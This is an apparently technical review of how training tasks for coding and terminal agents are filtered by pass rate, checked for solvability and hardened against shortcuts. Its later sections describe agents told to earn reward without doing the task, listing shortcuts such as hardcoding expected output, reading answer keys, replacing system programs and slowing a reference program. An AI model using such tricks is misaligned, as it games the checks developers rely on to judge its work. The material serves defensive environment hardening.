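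Reviewers are more useful if they state their objections in a form that someone can run. For example, a reviewer that thinks a test is too strict can write a correct solution that it expects the test to reject, as Liu and colleagues' agent did.

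## Filtering tasks by how often a model solves them

Many developers have a solver model attempt each task several times, then discard the tasks it solves too rarely or too often. The main purpose is to save compute, because a model learns most from tasks it solves only some of the time. The filter also removes some broken tasks, but it is much less reliable for that purpose.

### Why a group needs successes and failures

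Under the advantage formula given earlier, a group of rollouts with identical rewards teaches the model nothing. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every rollout succeeds and that every rollout fails.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, *G* = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, *G* = 16 |
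|---|---:|---:|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

At a pass rate of 5%, about two thirds of the groups of eight are wasted.

Some recipes subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, which further favours tasks the model solves about half the time. In a group of eight rollouts, the squared advantages then add up to 2 if four succeed, but only to 0.875 if one does.

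Uniform groups are common. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mined tasks from R2E-Gym, 35.0% of early rollouts were in groups where every rollout failed, and 16.6% were in groups where every rollout succeeded. The total, 51.6%, is 36 times the share they would expect if every rollout had the same chance of success. Many tasks must therefore be very easy or very hard for a given model.

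### Choosing the model and the thresholds

*ProgAgent* (Li, He et al., 2026) screened 250 machine-built tasks in which an agent uses tools to work with a database and files. Each task comes in four sizes, the largest with eight times as many database rows as the smallest. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted each size eight times, and a task stayed in the dataset only if its pass rate was above 0 and below 0.8 at every size, meaning one to six successes in eight attempts. The filter removed 35 tasks and kept 215.

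DeepSeek V4 Pro is far stronger than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the models that Li and colleagues then trained. A weak model may always fail a task that a strong model solves half the time. Even after learning to imitate high-scoring attempts by a teacher model, the smaller models earned no reward on the three larger sizes when they had to call the tools directly instead of through code. That part of the reinforcement learning used only the smallest size.

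Screening with the model being trained avoids this mismatch, but a task it never solves may be hard or impossible. Some recipes therefore use two models. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a small model from Xiaomi, describes removing mathematics problems that advanced models could not solve, then removing those that an earlier version of the small model solved in more than 90% of 16 attempts.

*Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used two models. It started with 3.3 million mathematics problems from existing datasets chosen using OpenDataArena, a platform that ranks training data. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem four times without writing out its reasoning, and removing every problem it solved at least once left 815,300. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then attempted each remaining problem five times with reasoning. Removing the problems it never solved left 459,600. The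 dataset is for supervised training, but the same filter could select problems for reinforcement learning.

Removing only the easy problems can raise the share of defective ones. A wrong answer key makes a problem look hard, because correct answers never match it. Suppose that 5% of the 3.3 million keys were wrong and the small model never matched one of them. All 165,000 of those problems would remain after the first step, and their share of the dataset would rise from 5% to 20%. The second step would remove most of them, except where the larger model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

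The best range of pass rates is also uncertain. The formula above is symmetrical around 50%, but two studies favour harder problems. The training method in *ReNCE* (2026) worked better when it used only problems with at least half the attempts failing than when it just excluded uniform groups. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium to moderately harder problems during training improved the final results, but moving to even harder ones made them worse.

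### How noisy eight rollouts are

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. If a model succeeds in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 16% to 84%. If it succeeds in none, the interval runs from 0% to about 37%. The table shows how the *ProgAgent* rule would treat a task at one size.

| True pass rate | No successes: discard | One to six: keep | Seven or eight: discard |
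|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 81.3% |

Applying the rule at four sizes compounds the errors. A task with a true pass rate of 70% at every size belongs in the dataset, but it has a 31% chance of satisfying the rule at all four.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied this noise with a very small model and 1,023 human-written mathematics problems. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, so with eight attempts, a hard problem is one the model never solved. They estimate that if a developer screened the same model twice with eight attempts per problem, only 63% of the problems labeled hard by at least one screen would be labeled hard by both. Raising that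 share to 80% would take about 40 attempts per problem, and raising it to 90% would take about 242.

A score of zero is especially easy to misread, because the model may still be able to solve the problem. Of 218 problems that earned no reward in at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once when given 128 separate attempts at each.

Noisy labels may harm training less than they harm judgements about single tasks. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of the hard set, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small.

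### Filtering during training

A pass rate measured before training goes out of date as the model improves. Under dynamic sampling, the training system generates more groups of rollouts than it needs and trains only on those that contain both successes and failures, so a task that is too hard today can become useful later. But generating the discarded groups still uses compute, and as the model masters more tasks, more groups contain only successes and are discarded.

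Liu and colleagues reduce this waste by retiring a task after one group with eight successes or three consecutive groups with none. In one run, the share of rollouts in uniform groups fell from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500. The rule for failed tasks made no clear difference to accuracy, which averaged 53.2% with it and 53.9% without it. A model with a true pass rate of 5% on a task has a 29% chance of failing every attempt in the first three groups, so the rule also retires some tasks the model could have learned from.

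Models can forget tasks they no longer practise. In a later run, Liu and colleagues retested a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks it had mastered and no longer trained on. Its average reward on them fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, while a 9-billion-parameter model stayed close to 0.97. *MiMo* reports that removing solved problems entirely made training unstable, so its training draws from a pool of solved problems 10% of the time.

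Repeated attempts during training can also make the estimates less noisy. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a running average that combines each new pass rate with earlier ones:

*p* = *α p*(past) + (1 − *α*) *p*(now)

A larger *α* gives a steadier estimate, but one that takes longer to reflect the model's progress.

If a model writes the tasks, it can also rewrite them until they reach the target difficulty. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a model write coding tasks for real projects and measure how often the latest version of the model in training solves them. The task-writing model then revises tasks that are too easy or too hard. The target was a pass rate of 50% in the first four rounds and anything above 0 and up to 50% in the fifth.

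### Using pass rates to find broken tasks

One task in *FrogNano* shows how a pass rate depends on both a task's difficulty and its quality. The task concerns a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The code, tests and reference solution stayed the same while the instruction changed.

| Instruction | Pass rate |
|---|---:|
| Leaves out whether the endpoints count and how to measure the width | 0% |
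| Defines both | 50% |
| Names the class and method to fix and gives an input that fails | 100% |

The first version scores 0% because it lacks information the solver needs. A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove this defective task, along with sound tasks that are too hard for the solver.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a model to judge whether mined tasks from SWE-rebench had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Tasks with no successful attempts were much more likely to be poor than tasks with high pass rates.

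A very high pass rate can also be a warning sign, because loose tests and shortcuts make a task easier. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 4,889 tasks whose tests they had judged too loose, and by step 250 it had mastered 40.9% of them. With stricter tests for the same tasks, it mastered 29.0%. In the Qwen team's training data, rollouts that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts.

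Still, an upper threshold is a poor way to find these faults. It rejects many easy tasks that are sound, and it misses tasks with a shortcut that the solver finds half the time, because their pass rate looks ideal. The *FrogNano* tasks from the first four rounds were meant to have a pass rate of 50%, but their tests covered an average of only 28% to 34% of the requirements in the instructions.

### How the SWE-Gym study found false rejects

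*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (November 2026) is the most direct test of pass-rate filtering as a quality check. The mined dataset it covers, SWE-Gym, has human-written instructions.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every assertion, or individual condition, in a task's fail-to-pass tests, looking for any that could reject a correct fix. They did not know how often any model had solved the task. If either model flagged a condition, each wrote a fix that followed the instruction but differed from the reference solution in the relevant detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as falsely rejecting only if such a fix failed the tests and the model that wrote it considered it reasonable. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the result.

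The audit found false rejects in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged conditions without seeing the audit's verdicts. They agreed that the instruction and code left the required detail open in all 8 conditions from tasks the solver never solved, but in only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The audit therefore probably overcounts faults in tasks that the solver sometimes solves.

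The researchers repaired 184 tasks, nearly all by adding missing requirements to the instruction. In one task, a test required an exact error message that the instruction didn't give. After they added a sentence with the message, the solver succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

### What dropping never-solved tasks removes

To study training, the researchers drew 512 original tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had attempted eight times each. They left out tasks it always solved. In the table, a task counts as falsely rejecting only if the researchers failed to repair it.

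| | Never solved | Solved one to seven times | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falsely rejects | 57 | 85 | 142 |
| Other tasks | 20 | 350 | 370 |
| Total | 77 | 435 | 512 |

Among the tasks that were never solved, 74% reject correct work, compared with 20% of those that were sometimes solved. The shares are 68% and 13% if only faults confirmed by both models are counted.

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 57 of the 142 falsely rejecting tasks (40%) and 5% of the others, lowering the share of falsely rejecting tasks from 28% to 20%. These rates depend on the mix of tasks. The researchers had limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, but 54% of the tasks in the pool they drew from were never solved. By the study's percentages for that pool, the same filter would remove about 82% of the falsely rejecting tasks and about 29% of the others. Roughly 18% of the remaining tasks would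 still falsely reject.

The tasks that the filter removes had little influence on training. Across three training runs on the 512 tasks, 2,365 groups had mixed rewards. Falsely rejecting tasks that were never solved produced 21 of these groups, while those that were sometimes solved produced 461 (19.5%). The filter would therefore remove 40% of the falsely rejecting tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that such tasks produce.

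In one of the remaining tasks, the instruction is to add a warning that the data library pandas will stop supporting a certain kind of input. The instruction doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original project. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training then favoured recalling the project's text over other correct ways of doing the task.

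The filter is no better at finding false accepts. In the study's audited tasks, incorrect patches made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches, whether the solver had passed once in eight attempts or every time.

### Training on original and audited tasks

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The filtered set replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones. The audited set left out the tasks the audit had rejected and closely matched the original set in difficulty. A fourth set added tests to 143 of the audited tasks to catch false accepts. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded on tasks outside the training data.

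| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Average gain, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

Every run on the audited tasks gained more, averaged over the two benchmarks, than any run on the original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired instruction, so the gain comes mainly from removing and replacing faulty tasks. The added tests made no detectable difference, but they caught only about a quarter of the false accepts.

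The result for the filtered set is less certain because one of its three runs did badly on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's 1.4 but well below the audited set's 3.9.

A pass-rate filter aims to produce mixed groups, and of the first three sets, the filtered one did so most often, at 70.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the audited set and 61.6% for the original. It also had the highest reward during training, but a developer who relied only on these figures would have chosen the wrong dataset.

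The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. Much of the work went into writing and running alternative fixes, which may not always be necessary. Claude's first reading alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. The researchers did not test whether training on a dataset screened by one such reading would produce an equally good model.

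## Telling a broken task from one the solver cannot yet solve

A task that no model solves may be broken, or it may be sound but too hard for the models that tried it. A reference solution that passes the grader helps tell these cases apart because it shows that the reward can be earned. Without a trusted reference solution, a developer can count a task as solvable only if some model solves it, and so also discards sound tasks that are too hard for the models.

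### How Endless Terminals decides what is solvable

The last of the four stages in Endless Terminals keeps a task only if o3 solves it at least once in 16 attempts. The earlier stages check that the tests fail on the untouched container, but none produces a reference solution, so o3's success is the only evidence that the tests can pass.

This filter removed about half of the candidates, leaving 3,255 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it imposes a "capability ceiling" by removing tasks beyond o3's ability as well as faulty ones. They don't report how many discarded tasks were of each kind.

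The tasks that remain are fairly easy for strong models. o3 solved about half of them in all 16 attempts. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 250 tasks from each of several datasets. The model solved 92% of the Endless Terminals tasks on its first attempt, but only 49% of the tasks in their own synthetic dataset, TMax, which they had not screened for solvability. Their pipeline is also designed to produce harder tasks, so the screen may explain only part of the gap.

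The ceiling matters less when the model being trained is much weaker than the solver. Before training, Gandhi and colleagues' smallest model solved only 4.0% of held-out tasks from the pipeline, so tasks that o3 could solve were hard enough for it. Many of them would be too easy for a model as strong as o3 to learn from.

### What sixteen failures show

If a model fails a task 16 times out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 0% to about 21%. How likely the task is to be broken depends on how many of the candidates are hard but sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are broken, 200 are sound but have a true pass rate of 5%, and the other 600 are sound and easy.

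| Kind of task | Candidates | Chance of 16 failures | Discarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broken, never gives a reward | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Sound, with a pass rate of 5% | 200 | 44% | 88 |
| Sound and easy | 600 | Almost 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 288 |

The 44% is 0.95¹⁶. Of the 288 discarded tasks, 88 are sound, or about 31%. The screen loses 11% of all the sound tasks but 44% of the hard ones. In general, if a share *d* of candidates is broken and a share *h* of the sound ones has pass rate *p*, then after *n* attempts

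share of discarded tasks that are sound = (1 − *d*)*h*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*d* + (1 − *d*)*h*(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

This assumes that the remaining sound tasks are easy enough to pass at least once.

Endless Terminals discarded about 50% of its candidate tasks. If 20% of all candidates were broken and unsolvable, then 60% of the discarded tasks were sound. If 45% were, only 10% of the discarded tasks were sound. The discard rate is consistent with either case.

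### Testing a solvability filter on sound problems

Another way to measure the loss is to run a filter on problems already known to be solvable. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this with MATH500, a set of human-written problems with known answers. Their filter uses a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to judge whether a problem can be solved.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Wrongly rejected | Loss rate |
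|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 | 134 | 66 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 30% |

The filter rejected 30% of all problems and about half of those at the hardest level. A judging model can therefore wrongly flag a problem as faulty because it is hard, even when the model only reads it.

The same filter kept 70,000 of 150,000 synthetic problems. A model trained to imitate solutions to those 70,000 averaged 71.2% on two benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for a model trained on the full set. When Seegmiller and colleagues cut both sets to 45,000 problems, the scores were 69.4% and 69.6%, so filtering did not noticeably improve the dataset. These results come from supervised training, and unsolvable problems may harm reinforcement learning differently.

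Automatic filters can also remove some kinds of problem more than others. *InfoSynth* (2026) reports that filtering generated programming problems disproportionately removed those with many interacting constraints and those that need exact numerical results. For the numerical problems, the model often wrote a correct solution but put the wrong expected values in the tests. Discarding these tasks gives the solver less practice in the skills they require.

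### Why models never solved 125 Terminal-Bench tasks

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) investigated why no model had honestly passed 125 tasks in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a human-made benchmark. They applied the following rules in order and assigned each task to the first category that fitted.

| Rule | Category | Tasks |
|---|---|---:|
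| The reference solution fails | Broken reference | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| Saved evidence shows that an exploit defeats the grader | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| At least one reference run exists, and all such runs pass | Still credible as hard | 78 |
| The evidence fits none of these rules | Undecided | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) had a demonstrable problem, while 78 (62%) were still plausibly sound but hard. Deleting all 125 would probably have removed more sound tasks than broken ones.

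Two tasks with a pass rate of 0% show why the pass rate alone is not enough to tell a broken task from one the solver cannot yet solve. Models failed the first, iron-codex, in all 33 attempts, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although its reference solution passed. All 18 attempts at the second, pipeline-tied-weights, ended in an infrastructure failure before the models had done any substantial work.

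Some of the 78 credible tasks may still be faulty. Only 25 of them had two or more reference runs, and a passing reference solution doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions. In the SWE-Gym study, the graders for 74% of the never-solved tasks rejected correct work. Terminal-Bench's reviewers may have kept that rate lower, but Lue Chee Lip and colleagues did not measure it.

A low pass rate doesn't show why solvers fail, either. Among submissions that Terminal-Bench rejected, the average pass rate was 17% for ambiguous tasks and 18% for broken or unstable ones. It was 41% for tasks with hackable graders, so a filter that flags unsolved tasks would miss many of them.

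### Proving that a solution exists

A developer can prove that a task is solvable while building it, without relying on a solver to complete it. *Anchor* (2026) describes tasks with constraints on sourcing, manufacturing and capacity. Its pipeline creates a task only after a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, finds an acceptable end state. The pipeline rejected 732 sets of parameters while producing 300 tasks, and the run took about 11 minutes.

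This method takes few resources and does not limit task difficulty to what models can do. However, it works only where a developer can express the task as formal constraints. It also proves only that an acceptable end state exists, so a task could pass even if its instruction omits a constraint that the solver would then have to guess.

Breaking working code also guarantees that a solution exists, and it covers a wider range of software tasks. Having a model write the solution first also guarantees a solution, but the builder model can then produce only tasks that it can solve itself.

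### Giving the solver a hint

If a solver fails a task alone but succeeds with help, the grader accepts at least one solution. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to select synthetic terminal tasks. Each task has a private hint that lists the key steps and expected intermediate states. One agent attempts the task with the hint and another without it.

| Without the hint | With the hint | Decision | Possible explanation |
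|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Keep | The task is hard, or the instruction omits something that the hint supplies |
| Succeeds | Either result | Discard | The task is too easy for the solver, or its grader is too loose |
| Fails | Fails | Discard | The task is broken, or too hard even with the hint |

The tests must also fail on the starting state and pass after the successful attempt with the hint. Only 33.6% of candidates passed the whole pipeline, which includes several other filters, so this figure doesn't show how many tasks the hint test removed.

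The result in the first row can also come from a defective task. If a grader requires a file name that appears only in the hint, the solver will fail without the hint and succeed with it, and the test would keep the task as a good example of a hard one. Hua and colleagues reduce this risk by reviewing the instructions beforehand. Human judges accepted 91% of task plans after that review, up from 72%, so some unclear plans probably remained. A further check could reject any task whose hint supplies a requirement missing from the instructions.

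A worked example from a different problem avoids this leak. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, took 98 mathematics problems that the model gpt-oss-120b had failed to solve in eight attempts, although stronger models had found the known answers. They gave gpt-oss-120b an easier problem that used some of the same reasoning, along with its solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose from 0% to 46.9%.

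The example couldn't supply a requirement missing from the original problem, so success was better evidence that the original was sound. The solver might also have solved some of the 78 without help if given more attempts. It didn't solve the other 20, though they were solvable, so failure with an example doesn't prove that a problem is broken. The method also requires a suitable example for each problem, and Lu and colleagues wrote theirs from solutions that stronger models had already found.

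Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose giving the solver progressively larger hints while keeping everything else fixed. A task solved after a small hint may have lacked context, while one that requires extensive guidance is more likely to be genuinely difficult. They have not yet run this experiment.

### More attempts, longer attempts and stronger models

More attempts rescue tasks that a model solves occasionally. The table gives the chance that a sound task still looks unsolvable, assuming independent attempts.

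| True pass rate | After 16 attempts | After 64 attempts | After 256 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 44% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Only the unsolved tasks need more attempts. In the earlier example, giving each of the 288 discarded tasks another 48 attempts would take up to 13,824 rollouts and recover about 80 of the 88 sound tasks, or at most about 170 rollouts per recovered task. The extra attempts would not help with sound tasks that the model can't solve at all, and they would give faulty graders more chances to accept wrong work.

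A solver can fail a sound task because its attempts are cut short. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of mathematics problems after removing most of the easy ones. Raising its limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens per response reduced the share of problems it never solved in eight attempts from 33.1% to 10.6%. Developers should check whether failed attempts ran out of tokens, time or permitted actions before concluding that the task is broken.

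A stronger solver can make a larger difference. Wu and colleagues tested several models on their synthetic programming tasks, scoring each solution by the share of voted tests it passed. DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed every test on 23.7% of tasks and fewer than a fifth of the tests on 13.1%. For GPT-5 at its high setting, those figures were 67.0% and 3.1%. Wu and colleagues treat GPT-5's lowest scores as a sign of possible flaws in the tasks, but an even stronger model might solve some of them.

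A stronger model can solve harder tasks, but some valid tasks will still be too hard for it, and it usually costs more per attempt. A developer whose own model is already the strongest does not have this option.

### Setting unsolved tasks aside

Developers can keep unsolved tasks in a separate pool and try them again when a better solver arrives. Storage costs little, and no task enters training until some model solves it, but each new solver requires another round of attempts. Recording why each task failed would reduce the computation needed for that round, because developers could start with the tasks most likely to be sound.

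*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes two filtering steps that could supply such records. GPT-5.4 first read 14,399 tasks from an earlier version of TMax and judged 35.8% of them free of defects. It then attempted each of those tasks twice, and Yao and colleagues dropped any that it failed both times. About 3,500 tasks remained, which implies that GPT-5.4 found no defects in roughly 1,650 tasks that it then failed to solve.

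Many of those 1,650 may also have been faulty. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed a sample of tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed that 94 of the 105 tasks GPT-5.4 had called defective were faulty, but it also found defects in 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. The clean sample is small, but it suggests that a developer should review unsolved tasks again before labeling them "too hard".

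The judging model can also be given the option to label a problem "unknown". In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), GPT-5 mini labels mathematical statements written in Lean as solvable, unknown or unsolvable, and the pipeline removes only the unsolvable ones. This should lose fewer hard problems than forcing a yes-or-no answer, but it also lets in broken problems that were labeled unknown.

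### Admitting tasks that run but remain unsolved

The most permissive approach is to admit any task that runs correctly. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated tasks in which an agent tries to improve a supplied machine-learning program, the baseline. A task passed if GPT-5 completed one run without an error and got a finite score, even if it didn't beat the baseline. If the run failed, GPT-5 repaired or rewrote the code and tried again. Of 914 candidates, 555 passed.

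Cai and colleagues then had GPT-5 attempt each task up to 256 times.

| Result over all attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistently improved the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes improved it | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produced valid solutions but no improvement | 123 | 22.2% |
| Produced no valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

Requiring an improvement over the baseline would have removed 195 tasks (35.1%), which Cai and colleagues interpret as being at or beyond the limit of GPT-5's ability. That is plausible for the 123 with valid solutions, although some baselines may have left no room for improvement. The 72 with no valid solution are more suspicious, because submitting something valid should be much easier than beating the baseline. However, the roughly 34,000 attempts average only about 61 per task, so some of the 72 may have had far fewer than 256 attempts.

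Ivison and colleagues also skip the solvability screen when they build TMax. They report that roughly 40% of cases have no successful attempt, and their training system drops groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training, 29.6% after training on TMax, and 28.4% after training on Endless Terminals with the same recipe. The 1.2-point difference between the datasets is within the margin of error. The unsolved tasks did no obvious harm, but TMax also has more tasks, a wider range of subjects and repaired graders, which could have hidden a small effect.

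Broken tasks left in training mainly waste rollouts. A developer can limit the waste by retiring a task after three groups of eight rollouts all fail. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the 200 broken tasks would use 4,800 rollouts before being retired, while screening every candidate with 16 attempts would use 16,000. But if the model in training is weaker than the screening model, this rule may retire more of the hard, sound tasks than screening would.

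A broken task that never gives a reward wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. A task that the model can pass only through an exploit is more dangerous. It also looks unsolvable at first, but if the model eventually finds the exploit, that attempt will be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and training will reinforce it.

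## Sending agents to look for shortcuts

A developer can search for shortcuts before training by telling an agent to earn the reward without doing the task. The attacking agent works in the same sandbox a solver would use, and the grader scores its attempt as usual. If the attempt earns full reward, a judging model, a person or a program checks whether the agent cheated or did the work, and one confirmed shortcut is enough to classify the task as hackable.

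That last check matters because attackers often solve the task honestly. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 4,848 passing attempts on hackable terminal tasks by three models they had told to cheat. A judging model classed about a quarter of these attempts as legitimate solutions. The share was 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who counted every pass as a shortcut would discard many sound tasks, especially easy ones.

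Judges do better when they can read the attacker's reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each attempt looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of the shortcuts from full records, but 44% from records with only the commands and their output.

### What the shortcuts have in common

Bercovich and colleagues sorted 3,632 confirmed shortcuts into eleven classes. The table shows the five largest, and one attempt can belong to several.

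| Class | Attempts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passes the tests without implementing any real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Fabricates the expected output instead of computing it | 1,071 | 29% |
| Follows the letter of the instruction but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Reads the grader's code or an answer key | 529 | 15% |
| Replaces or alters system programs or libraries | 428 | 12% |

The two largest classes of shortcut mostly work because the tests check too little, so hiding the grading files or moving the grader to a separate sandbox would do little to stop them.

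A task can also have several unrelated shortcuts. In one synthetic task, the solver had to set up a virtual display. Attackers passed it in three ways, by faking the installed packages, the running process or the program that reports the display's settings.

### How many terminal tasks are hackable

Three papers from 2026 appear to report the same search, but they give different totals. Three models looked for shortcuts in tasks from five collections without seeing the graders. According to Bercovich and colleagues, over 40,000 first-stage attempts, more than 20 per task, found 395 tasks with a possible shortcut. Further attempts, automated classification and spot checks by people narrowed these to 331.

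*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reported 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968 (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reported 409 out of 1,860 (22%). The table gives all three counts on the same basis.

| Paper | SETA (1,376 tasks) | Other four collections (484 tasks) | All 1,860 tasks |
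|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 241 | 90 | 331 (17.8%) |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 238 | 85 | 323 (17.4%) |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 238 | 171 | 409 (22.0%) |

The June total of 1,968 includes 108 tasks twice because some collections overlap. Correcting this raises the June rate from 16% to 17.4%. The remaining difference comes entirely from Terminal-Bench and related collections, where the count doubled. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 to 47 of its 89 tasks.

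Neither paper explains the increase. Both describe the same three attackers and the same 3,632 shortcuts, and the October total exceeds the 395 candidates from the first stage. The researchers therefore seem more likely to have changed how they counted tasks than to have run a new search.

This uncertainty doesn't affect SETA, a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks. All three papers put its rate of hackable tasks at about 17%, which makes it the most useful of these figures for machine-built training data. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments where the judge had confirmed a shortcut and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, probably fewer than about 6% of the flagged tasks are false alarms. The search probably missed some hackable tasks, so the true rate may well be higher than 17%.

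### How the attacker changes the result

Zeng and colleagues also tested newer attackers on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each of three conditions. In the first, a "blind" attacker saw only what a solver would see. In the second, the attacker also received descriptions of eight publicly documented shortcuts. In the third, it could read the grader's code but got no descriptions. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded through a shortcut, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol.

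| Attacker | Blind | Given known shortcuts | Given the grader's code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The 102 tasks include only ones that a smaller model could solve, so they are not a random sample. But the measured rate on these same tasks ranges from 37% to 100%, depending on the attacker and what it can see.

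A blind attacker has the same information as a solver in training, but far fewer attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a certain shortcut, an attacker with three attempts has a 3% chance of finding it, while ten groups of eight training rollouts have a 55% chance. A solver not told to cheat may be less likely to find it on each attempt, but a few blind attacks can still miss shortcuts that a solver would find during training.

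Letting the attacker read the grader partly makes up for the small number of attempts. In one GPU programming task, the grader compared the speed of the solver's program with that of a reference program. In 49 attempts without access to the grader, no attacker found the shortcut of slowing down the reference program. Attackers that could read the grader found this shortcut twice, according to Zhong and colleagues.

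Extra blind attempts help less than the single-attempt success rate suggests, because some tasks are hacked in almost every attempt and others in none of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of its individual blind attempts. If every task had been equally hackable, three attempts would have found a shortcut in 82% of tasks, but they found one in only 68.6%.

### When the "exploit" is the correct fix

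For code tasks, a developer can run a suspicious patch instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Rajan tested an attacker on 49 tasks from two Python projects in the human-filtered SWE-bench Verified. He gave the attacker the instruction and the fail-to-pass tests, and in two of the three set-ups he added the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was not allowed to reproduce. The attacker wrote up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed high confidence.

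Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. Three runs with the stronger attacker, including the comparisons, cost less than $15 in model use. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only cases in the instruction |
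|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

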